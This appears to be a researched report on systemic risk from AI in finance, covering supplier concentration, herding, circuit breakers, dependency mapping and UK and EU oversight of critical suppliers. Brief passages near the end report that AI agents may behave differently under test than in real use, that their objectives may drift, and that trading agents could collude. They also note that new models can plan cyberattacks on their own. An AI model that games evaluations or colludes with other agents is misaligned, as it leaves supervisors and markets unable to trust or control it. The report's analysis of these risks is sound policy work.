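Human review might catch some flaws before they do harm, and very few of the AI uses in the 2024 survey were fully autonomous. But the survey counted uses rather than the money at stake, and firms rated only 16 per cent of uses as highly important. 凤凰网 reports that in 2026, 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Human review helps less if the reviewer cannot judge the model's advice. Only 34 per cent of firms in the 2024 survey said they fully understood their AI, and the Bank of England attributed the gaps in understanding largely to models from outside suppliers.

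Worldwide, 76 per cent of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent used Google's and 35 per cent Anthropic's. More than half of the firms that answered were fintechs, which used OpenAI more than traditional institutions did (85 per cent against 64), so the 76 per cent figure probably overstates OpenAI's reach among banks. The BIS economists say the five largest providers supply over 80 per cent of the models in use, but the survey's counts suggest about 70 to 80 per cent.

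The average firm named between two and three providers, but these may not be backups for one another. For example, a bank may use one provider's model to write code and another's to answer customers, without having prepared either to take over from the other.

### Open models and in-house systems

If every bank used the same open model, they would still share any flaw in it. How much the model reduced the risk of an outage would depend on where the banks ran it.

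| Arrangement | Can one flaw reach many firms? | Can one outage stop many firms? |
|---|---|---|
| All rent one supplier's model | Yes | Yes |
| All run the same open model on one cloud | Yes | Yes, if the cloud fails |
| All run the same open model on their own computers | Yes | Unlikely |
| Each builds its own model from the same data, on its own computers | Yes, if the flaw is in the data | Unlikely |

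Many firms cannot run everything themselves. In the Cambridge survey, 24 per cent of financial firms used their own premises or a local cloud, and 46 per cent used Amazon's cloud. The FPC notes that even firms that build their own models may rent computing power and buy data.

When a supplier updates a model that it runs for its customers, they may all receive any new mistake at about the same time. A bank with its own copy of an open model can test the new version first and choose when to switch. But fixing a flaw in an open model takes longer, because each bank has to install the correction, whereas a supplier can correct its model for everyone at once.

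Open models also give outsiders a better chance of finding a flaw. Leitner and colleagues think the risks may be larger for proprietary systems that outsiders cannot audit. Banks can train an open model further on their own data, which should make their versions less alike, although errors from the original training may remain.

### Large banks and the too-big-to-fail problem

Large banks are best placed to build AI in-house because they have the money, staff and data. This supports the ECB article's prediction that AI could drive out smaller firms and leave more banks too big to fail. Such banks can often borrow cheaply because lenders expect the government to rescue them, and that expectation can encourage the banks to take more risk.

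In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the median number of AI uses was 39 at large UK banks, 49 at large international banks and nine across all firms. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says that larger firms across the economy adopted AI at over twice the rate of smaller ones. But a large bank has more departments that can use AI, and neither figure shows that small lenders are losing business. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 47 per cent of fintechs had reached an advanced stage of adoption, compared with 30 per cent of traditional institutions. More than half of the financial firms in its survey spent less than $100,000 a year on AI.

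Small firms can keep up on such budgets because they rent their models. Renting therefore eases the too-big-to-fail problem but increases dependence on suppliers. If rented models aren't good enough and a few giant banks with their own models take over most lending, those banks will not share a supplier, but a flaw in one bank's model could still misprice a large share of the country's loans.

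## What oversight did they recommend, and what has been done?

IMF staff thought that existing rules already dealt with many of the risks AI might bring to capital markets. Even so, the IMF made more specific recommendations than the other three institutions:

| Problem | What IMF staff recommended |
|---|---|
| Prices may move very fast in a shock | Recalibrate circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast, and review margin, the collateral that traders must post |
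| AI may shift trading to hedge funds and other nonbank financial institutions, where supervisors see less | Collect more data on large traders |
| Firms may share data, models or technology without knowing it | Ask regulated firms to map what their critical services depend on |
| A few AI suppliers may serve firms everywhere | Coordinate how authorities decide which suppliers are critical, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks |
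| AI may spread to over-the-counter markets, where traders deal with each other directly instead of on an exchange | Take steps to keep these markets honest, efficient and resilient |

Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI never caused a crisis, which makes them fairly safe advice.

Leitner and colleagues at the ECB wanted authorities to monitor the spread of AI and consider new rules if problems appeared that existing rules couldn't handle. The BIS mainly urged central banks to share data, knowledge and AI tools. In the Bank of England paper, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) chose to monitor first, using the survey of firms, intelligence from traders and supervisors, and the AI Consortium, where officials meet experts from finance, technology companies and universities. The FPC wanted this work to show whether it needed further measures, which ones, and when.

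### Circuit breakers and margin

A circuit breaker halts trading to give people time to respond when prices fall sharply. In the earlier example, ten funds each had to sell 20 of assets after prices fell by 5 per cent. During a 15-minute halt, people can check whether the news was true, restart models that have shut down, and find buyers who don't watch the market minute by minute, such as pension funds. With more buyers, prices fall less when the funds sell. But the funds still owe the same amount, so if trading resumes at the same price, each still has to sell 20. A halt therefore helps more when models have reacted to a false report than when funds have lost borrowed money.

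A badly designed halt can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. If traders expect the market to close after a 7 per cent fall, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to do it at 6. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when the main share index had moved by 5 per cent, and stopped it for the day at 7. The two limits were so close together that traders took the first halt as a warning to sell before the second. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities then suspended it.

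Trading models could make this worse, since a model trained on past halts might learn to sell just before one. They also make the limits harder to set. A limit loose enough that ordinary swings don't trigger it may let a very fast sell-off do most of its damage before trading stops. A halt on one exchange can also push the selling elsewhere, because a fund that cannot sell its shares may sell bonds instead. Bonds trade mostly over the counter, so there is no single exchange to close.

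Margin has a similar weakness. Suppose a trader has posted 5 of collateral on a position of 100. After a day of large price moves, the clearing house raises the requirement to 10, and the trader has to find another 5 in cash by the next morning. If hundreds of traders receive the same demand, many will sell something to meet it, and prices will fall again. Had the clearing house required 8 in calm markets, each trader would need only 2 more. But the extra collateral would be tied up all year, which makes trading more expensive. If AI speeds up large price moves, clearing houses will have less time to collect, which strengthens the case for higher margin in calm markets.

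Both tools would be easier to set if authorities knew who would have to sell. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes leveraged hedge funds following similar strategies in many government bond markets. Market intelligence suggested that such funds had helped push up French borrowing costs by cutting their positions, which they can do without AI. Better data on large traders would show which funds were exposed, but not whether their models would react alike to the next shock.

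### Mapping who depends on whom

To build a dependency map, each firm first lists its critical services and everything, inside or outside the firm, that it needs to deliver them. The regulator then combines the lists and looks for dependencies that appear on many of them. Suppose one bank buys fraud checks from a vendor in London, another buys them from a vendor in Dublin, and a third has written its own software. If all three systems run in the same data centre, only the regulator can see this, because it has all three lists.

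The method fails if the lists leave out the vendors' own suppliers. A bank knows its vendor because it signed a contract, but it may not know which language model the product uses or which cloud the vendor rents, and the vendor may change either. Only about a quarter of UK firms said in 2026 that they knew their outside systems in depth, so many maps would probably miss the shared dependencies. A regulator could fill these gaps by asking the suppliers directly, if it had the power to.

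To reveal the risk of herding, a map would have to show which models were trained on the same data, and AI developers often don't disclose that. The IMF's proposal also covers only regulated firms, so it could miss some of the hedge funds that its staff were worried about.

According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), from 2027 UK firms will have to report more about the third parties they rely on. This will give regulators somewhat better information about those dependencies.

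### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the Bank of England, accused the authorities of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight by the end of the year.

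Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the description in a letter of 1 April. Much of her letter lists work already under way, such as roundtables with banks and insurers, principles for managing model risk, and a Consortium project on how AI could speed up contagion in markets. In support of the FPC's patience, it also reports that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI, or AI agents that carry out a series of actions on their own, in a way that would pose a systemic risk. But the FPC expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and markets.

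The Bank offered less on stress tests than the Committee had asked for. The Committee wanted tests that would prepare firms. Breeden agreed that such tests were valuable, but the scenario analysis in the letter was mainly meant to guide the Bank's own thinking about how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets. The analysis would also feed into the Bank's wider stress tests, and the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the sector. None of this work is a dedicated test of what would happen to banks and funds if their trading models all sold at once.

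The Bank does have a suitable format for one, the system-wide exercise. The Bank asks many kinds of firm what they would do in a grim scenario, works out the combined effect, tells them, and asks again. An ordinary stress test only checks whether a bank's capital would last. With the ten leveraged funds, the first round would show that each planned to sell 20, and the second that each then had to sell another 6, which no fund could have worked out from its own books. A firm can say what its managers would do but may not know what its AI agent would do, so somebody has to run the agent and observe it.

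In *Project Logos*, which the BIS launched on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The BIS plans to compare them with simpler rule-based programs, look for what makes them trade alike, put them under stress, and try ways of changing their behaviour. The project tests the herding argument more directly than anything the four institutions published in 2024 and 2025, and it came out of the kind of shared work that the BIS had recommended. In June the BIS listed it as ongoing, with a report planned. Even good results will need careful interpretation, because the simulated fund managers will have no lenders, clients or lawyers unless the researchers add them.

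Monitoring first also has a timing problem. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software tasks AI models could complete had been doubling about every four months in 2024, and that the pace might have increased since. The Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years. If the length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold between surveys. The Bank has quicker sources, including its conversations with traders, but they don't replace a broad count of what firms are using.

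### Safeguards for AI agents

At Sintra, Breeden went further than in April. She said the Bank's rules were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve everything an agent did was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read this as a possible break with years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough. Seers seems right about the direction, but Breeden said only that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed", and she raised the safeguards for trading as questions for research.

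One idea was a guardrail, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Stopping all trading would work much like the halts described above. Switching off only the AI traders would be riskier because it would also remove the AI buyers, leaving people to absorb the remaining sales. An exchange would also need to know which orders came from AI, a category that is hard to define when a person approves a model's suggestion with one click.

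Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could take account of public policy. An agent might, for example, accept a slightly worse return in exchange for not selling into a falling market. A fund that did this alone would bear the cost while its rivals shared the benefit of a calmer market, so few funds would volunteer. A rule could bind all of them, but supervisors would then have to check agents' actual objectives. A model that passed their test might still sell in a crisis because, as Breeden mentioned, agents' objectives may drift and some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

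Internationally, the Financial Stability Board was working on the conduct of individual firms. In June it consulted on twelve "sound practices" for adopting AI responsibly, including one on cyber risk. Better risk management at each firm would reduce the number of flawed models, but it would do much less to reduce herding, because firms that all follow good practice can still sell at the same time, like the twenty bond funds.

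By November officials were giving more attention to AI agents. Jonathan Hall of the FPC warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's November report adds that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in interacting groups. However, the immediate threat it identifies from this is to cyber security and operations.

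### Cyber risk overtakes herding

Cyberattacks were the last of four areas of concern in the FPC's 2025 paper, but they were Breeden's most immediate concern at Sintra. The change followed the release of AI models in spring 2026 that were far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told firms what steps to take under existing rules.

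Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, explained the reasoning in a letter to the Treasury Committee on 9 July. An AI model that helps attackers find a flaw in widely used software could expose many firms at once. Tests had shown that the models could plan and carry out attacks by themselves, but not that they could reliably break into a well-defended bank, and at that point only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions.

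Bailey also warned that installing software corrections, or patches, in a hurry can cause outages even without an attack. A faulty CrowdStrike update caused outages in 2024. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in open-source software. Firms and suppliers have to assess such findings and install patches where needed. A bank that waits to test a patch stays exposed, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it fixes.

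The Bank therefore expected its system-wide cyber stress tests to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms together. It was also considering whether important firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or hand basic services to a stand-in facility. Breeden cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022, as an example of the second idea. The worst feature of supplier concentration is that customers have nowhere else to go. A stand-in would address this as long as it did not depend on the same cloud or software as the banks it replaced.

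Monitoring of cyber risk led to action within months, but the action consisted of guidance and plans for tests under existing rules, and published evaluations of the models had already made the danger clear. There may be no such warning of herding, because similar positions do little visible harm until a shock arrives.

### Direct oversight of suppliers

The UK's main new power over suppliers is the critical third parties regime, which lets the authorities directly oversee suppliers outside the financial sector whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Treasury decides which companies qualify, after consulting them and the regulators. The Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then demand information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them.

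The UK's rules for critical third parties (CTPs) took effect on 1 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). In October 2025 a cloud outage disrupted numerous financial firms, which Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites as a sign of their dependence on a few suppliers. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, 18 months after the rules, and covered units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported five more on 17 November, for BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

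The European Union moved faster under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Three EU-level financial regulators jointly decide which technology suppliers are critical to the finance industry, and Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported their first list.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Rules apply from | January 2025 | January 2025 |
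| First suppliers named | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Suppliers named | 19 on the first list | 9 by November 2026 |
| Who decides | Three EU financial regulators | The Treasury |

The EU's list is longer, but the UK regulators' powers look more usable. The EU overseers mostly issue recommendations to suppliers. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier, but with a large cloud company that would cause the kind of outage the act is meant to prevent. The UK regulators can impose rules on the supplier itself. They are still working out who should pay for the oversight, and their consultation on recovering the cost runs until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

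Both regimes aim to keep services running. The UK list includes BlackRock, whose Aladdin platform financial institutions use to manage investments, and regulators can now check that BlackRock could restore the services they oversee after a failure. But the UK regime would probably offer little help if such a platform worked perfectly and led all its users to underestimate the same risk, because no service would be disrupted. The same applies to an AI model that runs without a fault and gives a thousand funds the same advice.

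The Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud suppliers to be designated by the end of 2026. The list of nine included the cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic, although about three-quarters of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell AI models, but oversight applies only to their systemic services, which do not necessarily include those models. Leaving out the AI developers is defensible while banks use their models mainly for work that can wait a day, such as drafting code, but it becomes harder to defend as firms hand payments and trades to AI agents. Breeden said in her April letter that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability, but gathering the evidence takes time, and the UK rules don't bind a supplier until it is designated.
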